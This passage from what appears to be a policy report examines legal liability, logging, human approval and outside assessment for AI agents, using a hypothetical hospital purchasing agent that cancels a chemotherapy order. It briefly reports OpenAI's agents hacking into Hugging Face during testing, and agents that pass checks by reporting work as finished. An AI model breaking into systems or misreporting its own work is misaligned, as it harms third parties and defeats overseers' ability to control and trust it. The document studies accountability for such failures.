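Compulsory insurance faces a practical limit, because no insurer is likely to sell $50 billion of cover to one company. American law requires the operator of each large nuclear reactor to carry $500 million of private cover, and makes all the operators share costs above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. A similar scheme for AI would provide more compensation than a single firm's assets could cover, but the amount would still be limited.

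Weil's proposal is still better than ordinary strict liability for large risks, because it makes companies pay while they still can. But it works only if a model causes near misses before it causes a catastrophe, because the near misses trigger the damages.

### Europe's product rules

The EU has gone further than the United States in changing the law for ordinary victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems and services such as a model run on a remote server. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

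The manufacturer pays, and the maker of a defective component may also have to. In the hospital case, the software firm would pay, and perhaps the laboratory. The hospital would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent. Contracts can't take away a victim's claim.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the chemotherapy patients could sue but a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

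Victims still have to prove a defect, their injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a patient shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to hand over its evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
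- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a patient needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The firm then has to disprove it.

These rules address the patients' main difficulty in a negligence claim, which is that the firm holds the test records. But a firm can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower than reasonable care, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what a typical firm would have. It can still leave the first victims of an unforeseeable failure without compensation, unless their country has excluded the defence. If the firm continues to update an agent, the defence also depends on what was discoverable while the firm still controlled it. The firm would therefore find it hard to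 use the defence against patients at a second hospital once the first had reported the failure.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a provider or deployer had broken a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, the court would have presumed the causal link. The proposal would also have helped companies and people with losses that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims whom the product rules don't cover now depend on national laws.

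### The American bills

In the United States, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents led to several proposals in the autumn of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes its terms. The law professor Paul Ohm made two other suggestions at a Senate hearing on 30 September, which are described in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would apply even to developers who took reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

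The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, covers AI products in general. Bexis (2025), a blog on product liability law, lists the bill's four grounds for a claim.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what harm | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | The agent's developer | Hacking by the agent | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
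| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Whoever runs the agent | Hacking by the agent | The operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss |
| CLAIM Act draft | The agent's developer | Harm to third parties | The agent caused the harm; carelessness isn't required |
| Ohm: private lawsuits | Developers and deployers | Losses from a cyberattack | An AI agent carried out the attack |
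| Ohm: strict liability | Developers and deployers | Death or serious injury connected with an AI cyber incident | The incident caused the injury; carelessness isn't required |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Harm from an AI product | Negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill, but LaCasse mentions only plans to do so. The CLAIM Act is a "discussion draft", according to Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

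Hawley says his bill would make firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the test for developers that 葉 reports is closer to negligence, because a developer that *should* have known what its agent could do would be liable even if it never thought about the risk. That is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

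The bill would fill the gap in the current hacking statute, because prosecutors wouldn't need to find an employee who wanted a break-in. OpenAI knew it was testing agents with hacking skills, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The private lawsuits Ohm proposes would be simpler still for a victim such as Hugging Face. The current statute already lets some victims sue, but only if the defendant violated it, which again raises the question of intent.

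The Hawley–Murphy bill and Ohm's two changes would not help the chemotherapy patients, because the purchasing agent did not hack anyone. The CLAIM Act would help them most, if its final text covers an injury like theirs. But "developer" could mean the laboratory, the software firm or both, and a strict liability rule has to define the term clearly, because the court would not consider which of them was careless.

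### Developer, deployer or user

Some people think the law should first hold responsible whoever deploys the AI. The hospital chose the agent, knew what its patients needed and could have denied the agent access to cancer drugs. If only developers had to pay, the hospital would have less financial reason to be careful. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, has proposed a bill that would give developers some protection from lawsuits, though not for recklessness or wilful misconduct. She told NBC News that under the bill, licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers would be "ultimately responsible" for their advice and decisions when they use AI.

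That makes sense for a doctor who reads an AI's suggestion and can reject it. It works badly for an agent that acts overnight, because no professional makes a decision between the agent's error and the harm. The head of pharmacy would be responsible for a cancellation she never saw, which is the position Elish warns about.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the opposite approach and exempts every deployer and user. It also voids contracts that force smaller companies to reimburse frontier developers, which build the most powerful models. But it applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Few hospitals could pay for harm on that scale anyway. In everyday cases, exempting deployers would remove their incentive to take precautions, even though they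 often have an easy one available.

A better answer for everyday harm is *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party. Suppose the patients win £1 million, and the court puts 60% of the responsibility on the firm, 30% on the laboratory and 10% on the hospital. The firm goes bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, the patients would get £400,000. Under this rule, they can collect the whole £1 million from the laboratory and the hospital, which then have to divide the firm's share between them. This is hard on a hospital that was only 10% responsible, but otherwise the patients would bear the loss, and they weren't responsible at all. The EU directive uses this rule for everyone it makes liable, and a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow it across the supply chain.

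The AI LEAD Act would protect deployers without leaving victims unpaid. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent.

### Lawsuits in place of rules

The Trump administration also says developers should be liable, but it sees this as a reason not to pass new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than regulation. On 9 October a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if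 they don't.

Lawsuits have advantages over rules. Congress doesn't have to predict every way an agent can fail, and a court can look at what a particular company knew. Ohm praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for being flexible enough to deal with new problems. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried that regulation would let China get ahead.

The administration is relying on law that may not make anyone pay. Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), an executive order from June 2026 tells the Justice Department to prioritise cases against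 bad actors who use AI agents. That doesn't help when nobody intended the agent to do harm.

Rules also make lawsuits easier to win, so the two are only partly alternatives. If a regulation required approval before an agent could cancel a cancer drug, the patients would only have to show that the firm had ignored the regulation, and wouldn't need experts to testify about what a careful firm would have done.

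In September 2026 three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a bill that would write a standard of care into federal law by requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws. Depending on the bill's wording, those could include section 1714.46, California's ban on blaming the AI. The AI LEAD Act would instead let states keep or pass stronger protections, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

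### Open models and small firms

Strict liability is hardest on developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor the copies or switch them off. The developer also can't raise the price to cover its liability, because the weights are free. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such a developer strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version causes.

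Opponents fear that responsible developers would stop publishing weights and leave open models to foreign developers that American courts can't reach. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, partly because they help defenders too. These concerns are reasons to limit liability to severe harm and to deal with foreign developers directly, as the AI LEAD Act tries to do by making them register an agent in the United States. They don't justify an exemption, because a developer that can't recall a model knows this when it publishes it and should take care before release.

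The institute's bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which leaves out nearly all small companies. The EU protects hobbyists by excluding free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that software.

Neither exception helps a small firm that sells a purchasing agent. One lawsuit could put it out of business, while a large competitor could treat the same lawsuit as a business expense. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some American states have considered "safe harbours" for companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. With a safe harbour, a small firm would know exactly what it has to do. But this brings back the problem with negligence, because patients harmed by a compliant firm get nothing, and the firm has no reason to do more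 than the framework requires. If an insurer is willing to cover the firm, insurance would protect it without depriving patients of compensation.

### What insurers cover

Until recently, most ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so a company could argue that they covered it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use of AI. If the software firm's policy contains such a clause, the patients may win in court but find that the firm cannot pay them.

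Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover losses from mistakes by a chatbot or other AI tool, if the tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. The agent's test results affect whether these insurers offer cover and at what price, which gives the firm a reason to run the tests before any patient is harmed.

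Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. A pharmacist's mistake at one hospital does not affect other hospitals, so an insurer can spread the cost across its customers. But a fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could pay a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses from a single AI provider's mistake. Since most agents run on a few companies' models, this is a serious obstacle to compulsory insurance. Governments would probably have to limit the required cover or agree to pay losses that insurers could not, and taxpayers would then bear some of the cost meant for developers.

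### Payment without blame

Strict liability is the best of these rules for compensating the patients when everyone was careful. The firm pays them without anyone having to be found at fault, which is the correct result if the cancellation was an accident. The rule also gives the firm a reason to look for failures that it has no duty to find, though only for losses up to the value of its assets and insurance.

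Strict liability can hide carelessness because it makes companies more likely to pay quickly. In a negligence trial, the victims' lawyer has to show what the company's engineers knew, but under strict liability the lawyer can win without showing this. The Future of Life Institute's bill still allows negligence claims alongside strict liability claims, but few victims will choose the harder claim if both pay the same. Extra damages for proven recklessness would give victims a reason to choose it, though the company, rather than its engineers, would normally pay those damages.

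## Records, human oversight and outside checks

The chemotherapy patients may receive full compensation without learning why the agent cancelled the order, who let it cancel orders, or whether anyone could have stopped it. People can answer those questions only if the firm and the hospital kept records and gave a particular person the knowledge and power to oversee the agent. Outsiders also need a way to check the answers.

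### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but policymakers and designers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little.

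Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Severe agoraphobia can keep a person indoors even when she sees good reason to go out and help someone, so her behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

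The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, including in situations that haven't come up yet. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

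The purchasing agent fails in the same way if it compares only drugs, quantities and dates. The hospital has a reason to cancel true duplicates and a much stronger reason to keep an order that patients need. This agent would have cancelled the second order in either case. It would have scored perfectly if the firm had tested it only on true duplicates.

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, and choosing them is a moral decision. Suppose the hospital told the agent to cancel expensive drugs near the end of the financial year. The agent would be tracking the hospital's reasons well, and the hospital would be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for good conduct.

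The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Ordinary tracing is used after harm has occurred, as when a drunk driver is held responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. The tracing condition also applies beforehand, because it requires someone able and motivated to prevent the harm.

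A gap can arise when two people each have half of this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but expect the commanders to answer for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they have too little training. In the hospital, the firm's engineer might know that the agent sometimes merges similar orders and assume that the pharmacy checks them. The head of pharmacy might accept responsibility for the drug supply but believe that the agent doesn't make such mistakes.

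To fix this, the firm would have to show the head of pharmacy how the agent fails. Naming her as responsible in a contract wouldn't fix it, because she would know no more than before. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand whether an aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, the firm should let the hospital try the agent on the hospital's past orders before connecting it to live ones.

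The condition's wording is too generous to companies, because a head of pharmacy with the manual on her desk is "in a position to understand" the agent even if nobody gives her an hour to read it. The condition also can't help with a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed, since nobody was in a position to understand it. It is most useful for the more common problem where one person understands the agent and another accepts responsibility for it.

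### What to record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes records that would help people find out where, why, how and by whom an agent is used. An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a line of code in the request it sends to a supplier. It can point to an *agent card*, which describes the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. *Activity logs* record the agent's inputs and outputs. A regulator that received complaints about an agent could use the identifier to find the card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate.

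In the hospital case, investigators would need records of at least six things.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code on the cancellation that reached the supplier | Whether a clerk or an agent cancelled the order, and which agent |
| Versions | The laboratory's model and the firm's software as they stood that night | Whether a recent update introduced the error |
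| Instructions | The firm's rule about duplicates and the manager's standing task | What each of them asked for |
| Permissions | The agent's right to cancel orders, and the name of whoever granted it | Who could have withheld that right |
| Activity log | The two orders, the fields the agent retrieved, and the cancellation | What information the agent had |
| Approvals | Who approved the cancellation, when, and what they saw on the screen | Whether a person made the decision |

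Model versions are easy to overlook. If the laboratory replaces its model a month later, the firm can't rerun the two orders on the model that merged them unless somebody kept it. The activity log is much better evidence than the agent's account of its reasons, because it can show, for example, that the agent never retrieved the patient field.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations that use agents to give each one a unique identity and tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option helps only if the chain of supervising agents ends with a person. The framework also advises organisations to record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and any authority a user delegated to it. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give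 an agent more access than they have themselves, so a purchasing manager who isn't allowed to cancel orders for cancer drugs couldn't let an agent do it for her.

In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employees' records the agent may use and the largest total it may pay out. The system blocks anything outside these limits and records each step in a log that nobody can alter undetected. If the agent overpays someone while staying within the limits, the company knows who set them.

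*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build an agent to document its activities automatically, which no human employee does. But agents act too quickly and too often for ordinary monitoring to keep up, so even a complete log may go unread until something goes wrong.

### Failures at several hospitals

A single hospital's log can't show that the same mistake is happening elsewhere. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025), a paper for the think tank Research ICT Africa, recommends "trace codes" to track correlated failures. Suppose every log entry carried a code for the model and the version of the firm's instructions. If three hospitals lost drug orders in one month, an investigator could see that all three agents used the same instruction about duplicates, and that a fourth hospital with the same model but different instructions had no trouble. That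 would suggest the fault lay more with the firm than with the laboratory that built the model.

Rens and Haller would also require companies to disclose source code so that others can trace the causes of faulty behaviour. In this case the firm's code would show the instruction and the fields it compares, but the laboratory's code would show much less because the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

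### Who keeps the logs

The software firm runs the agent, so it can record everything the agent receives and does, whereas the supplier sees only the requests that reach its ordering system. The patients would then depend on records held by the company they are suing. A copy at the hospital would help, though the hospital may be a defendant too.

Complete logs also threaten privacy. An agent that reads pharmacy records will copy patients' names and treatments into its log. Chan and colleagues note that when agents do much of people's work, information about the agents is almost information about the people. They suggest giving each party only the detail it needs. The firm could receive logs without names, while an investigator with a good reason could ask the hospital for the full version.

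Some companies that sell access to language models promise business customers that they won't keep any logs. They can still monitor an agent as it runs, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. Monitoring may prevent harm, but without logs there is no record to examine afterwards. A hospital that buys such a service for confidentiality should keep its own log.

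### What developers disclose

The newest AI Agent Index shows how much outsiders can learn about 30 prominent agents. Staufer and colleagues collected public information up to the end of 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without details of tool use | 6 |
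| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can verify | 7 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |

Six agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary person's browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four have developers who have published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page.

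A missing entry in the index doesn't prove that a company lacks the practice. A company may give paying customers logs that it doesn't advertise, and for many business agents Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as one that only buys hospital supplies. But for most of the agents it does cover, a hospital choosing between products couldn't find out whether anyone outside the company had tested them.

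### Two minutes per approval

Many organisations rely on human approval to keep someone responsible. IMDA recommends it for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and cancelling a cancer-drug order overnight is arguably all three. Approval works when reviewers get few requests and have enough time to consider each one.

Suppose the software firm also uses agents to write its code, and they propose 200 changes a day. One of those changes might be the one that stops the purchasing agent from reading the patient field. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the firm needs

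200 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

of review every day. An engineer who reviews for seven hours can check 28 changes properly. If she has to approve all 200, she has about two minutes for each.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that nobody is then responsible for the changes. They say a person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one making it, and *capacity* if they have the time, attention and access to understand it well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both. The engineer has authority over all 200 changes but capacity for only 28. Her approvals become a ritual, and the company's records don't show the difference between these and real approvals.

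After a failure, she would say that she relied on the automatic tests. The tests passed because they checked what somebody had specified, or because the agent reported that it had finished. Nobody involved understood the change. Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding automatic tests makes matters worse, because a busy reviewer will see more green ticks and read even less of the code.

Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data. They assert that review collapses suddenly beyond some threshold, but it could just as well worsen gradually. They also look for responsibility only in the individual approvals. Whoever decided that one engineer should approve 200 changes a day had authority over that decision and could easily have calculated how long those reviews would take. If a faulty change slips through, the fault may lie with that manager, and blaming the engineer would make her what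 Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### What happened at one company

The best evidence on this question comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

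| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what Romanchuk and Bondar predict. Some of the changes approved without comment may have been read and needed none, but nearly a third of all changes had no human reviewer.

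Quality didn't visibly suffer, as the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of later fixes. That is some evidence that AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or that many human reviews had never caught much. But both measures miss faults that nobody noticed. Even if the code was just as good, fewer people could explain it, which matters to anyone who has to answer for a failure.

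He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and other evidence is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

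### Making approval mean something

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If only 20 of the 200 changes could affect patients, one engineer can review those in five hours. Tencent's coding agent, another of the Singapore framework's cases, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them or run commands. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. Someone still has to decide which actions are risky and should be able to defend the choice. They could easily misjudge a rule about duplicate orders as low-risk.

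IMDA also recommends measuring whether reviewers are paying attention, by tracking how often they reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Response times can reveal inattention, because nobody can assess a drug order in two seconds. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer rejects only one in 1,000, so it could take months to distinguish them from someone who approves everything without reading it. A better test is to insert deliberate mistakes and see who catches them. Airports test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

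### Owners of batches and systems

Romanchuk and Bondar give organisations three options. They can slow the agents enough for people to check their decisions, which gives up much of the benefit. They can let the system act without individual approvals and accept liability for the results. Or they can make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the system, instead of for each decision.

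Suppose the firm appoints an engineer as the owner of each day's 200 changes. She reads 28 of them, chosen at random, and doesn't pretend to have read the rest. If two of the 200 are faulty and she recognises a fault whenever she sees one, the chance that her sample misses both is

172/200 × 171/199 ≈ 74%.

On any one day she will probably find nothing. But if the agents keep making mistakes at that rate, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one within ten working days, and she can then stop the agents and look for the cause. Sampling is nearly useless for rare faults. If one change in 10,000 were faulty, she could expect to read for about 357 working days, well over a year, before seeing the first.

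Batch ownership therefore helps detect patterns but does little to prevent a particular harm. The hospital should still have a pharmacist approve each cancellation of a cancer drug, while an owner is responsible for the agent's routine orders.

An owner is a scapegoat unless she can change the agent's permissions, switch it off, and refuse more changes than she can sample properly. With those powers, she would meet the tracing condition, because she understands the system and knows that others will hold her responsible for it. If one faulty change gets past a sensible sampling plan, she owes an explanation but doesn't deserve blame, though she would if she had stopped sampling.

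### Reporting incidents

The firm chooses the owner, keeps the logs and decides who sees them, so it can hide a failure unless it has a duty to report it. Other hospitals need to hear about the first wrongful cancellation and about the times a pharmacist noticed a missing order in time.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional mistake that someone reports within ten days. People report more when they won't lose their licence for it. The same promise to an AI company would need limits, or the company could report a defect and keep selling the product.

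Mandatory reporting of AI incidents mostly covers the worst cases. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and a cancelled drug order would probably not qualify. In October, the White House task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, but it set no penalty for failing to do so.

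Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In July 2023, seven AI companies made commitments to the White House that included outside testing of their models before release, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping their promises. The average score was about half of the available points. The commitments companies made to the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary. A public promise still has some use because it gives the press, customers and perhaps a court a standard that the company chose for itself.

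### Assessors inside the laboratories

An outside test is of little use to buyers who can't see the results. The software company HubSpot, for example, had another firm try to break into its agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The right to publish results is therefore as important for outside testers as access to the agents.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff of the evaluation group METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

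OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside checks address a weakness in the knowledge condition. A company can deny that it knew about a danger as long as only its own staff have seen the evidence. That denial is much harder to sustain once an assessor has put a warning in writing. An independent assessor who had seen the alerts at OpenAI before its agents entered Hugging Face would also have had no release schedule to meet.

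Redactions can make an outside review much less useful to the public. When METR reported in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it. METR did tell them that important evidence was missing.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. No such assessor works inside the software firm or the hospital, which made most of the decisions about the purchasing agent. Even at the laboratories, a handful of assessors can't read everything, so they depend on engineers willing to tell them where to look.

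## The duties, risks and powers of individual engineers

An engineer who shows an outside assessor where to look takes a risk that her company doesn't share. She could lose her job, and her employer could accuse her of leaking secrets. If she says nothing and patients miss their chemotherapy, the company will probably pay, and the patients may never learn her name. In some other occupations, the law places such duties on individuals and helps them stand up to their employers.

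### What a licence does

In 1981 two walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A late change to the rods holding them up had doubled the load on some connections, and the structural engineers had approved the drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. They argued that designing the connections was the steel fabricator's job. Missouri's licensing board still revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge, because an engineer who seals a set of plans is responsible for them even if someone else worked out the details.

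American engineers call this position "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines it in *Responsible Charge* as direct control and personal supervision of the work, from conception to completion. Software doesn't change the rule. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) tells engineers that their authority to sign off work is personal and that they can't delegate it to a tool.

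A licence exposes an engineer to discipline, but it also protects her when she refuses to approve unsafe work. A board can end her career if she seals something unsafe, so she has a good reason to refuse, and her manager can't have someone without a licence seal the plans instead. Similarly, a hospital administrator can't replace a surgeon who won't operate with someone unlicensed. The engineer who wrote the purchasing agent's instructions has no such protection, because anyone at the firm may lawfully release the agent without her.

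But many designers of cars and aircraft have no licence either, because most American states exempt people who design products inside a manufacturing company from licensing.

### The duties in the ACM code

Software engineers do have codes of ethics. The best known comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. ACM (2018) treats the public good as the paramount consideration, and several of its principles apply to an engineer who saw the agent merge two orders in testing:

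- She must report signs of a risk that might result in harm. If her leaders do nothing, she may need to blow the whistle, but only after assessing the facts carefully, because a misguided report can also do harm.
- She must take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often or not deploy it.
- She must judge whether an assignment is feasible and advisable, and her own ethical judgment should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on it.
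- She must keep confidences, except where they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Even then, she should tell only the appropriate authorities.
- If she is responsible for unintended harm, she must undo or reduce it as far as possible.

The principle about unpredictable systems counters Matthias's view that unpredictability relieves makers of responsibility. Under the code, unpredictability is a reason to keep checking the system or to hold it back.

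ACM can do little to enforce its code. It has a committee that rules on complaints, but engineers don't need to belong to ACM to work, so expulsion wouldn't stop them from building more agents.

### Why malpractice law leaves software out

When a surgeon or a lawyer does careless work, the client can sue for malpractice. In a 1992 case between a New York hospital and its software supplier, the judge had to decide whether the supplier's programmers were professionals in this sense. He decided they weren't, because they lacked, among other things, a licence, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before money. The law professor Bryan Choi reports in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2021) that every court to consider the question has reached the same answer.

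Choi argues that professional status means a different standard of care, not the stricter one people often assume. Suppose most firms test purchasing agents only on true duplicates, and the patients sue an engineer who did the same. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can decide that the whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, it can ask only whether she followed a practice that her peers accept, and even acceptance by a minority school of thought may be enough. She would probably win the malpractice case but could well lose the ordinary negligence case.

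Professional status would also expose her to liability she doesn't face now. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi notes that a contract can't waive a malpractice claim, so a clause limiting the software firm's liability to a year's fees wouldn't protect her if the hospital sued. Clients can also recover purely financial losses for malpractice, which they often can't for ordinary negligence.

Choi thinks an occupation should get this treatment if its practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, if that uncertainty makes some bad outcomes inevitable, and if society needs the service anyway. He thinks ordinary software development qualifies. AI modelling, meaning the training of neural networks, is less clear-cut because much of the work follows standard recipes, though modellers still choose some settings by trial and error without knowing why they work. In 2024 he also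 doubted that society needed AI services the way it needs medicine. He compared them to early aviation, when American law made airlines strictly liable for crashes, and recommended the same rule for AI for the time being. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he would apply malpractice law to matters that require judgment and ordinary negligence where experts agree on good practice.

People rely on AI far more now than in 2024, so the comparison with early aviation is weaker. Choi's distinction between modelling and software also separates the engineers in the hospital case. The laboratory's engineers train a model, while the firm's engineer writes instructions, chooses tools and sets permissions. Her work is closer to ordinary software work, so she has the better claim to be a professional under his test.

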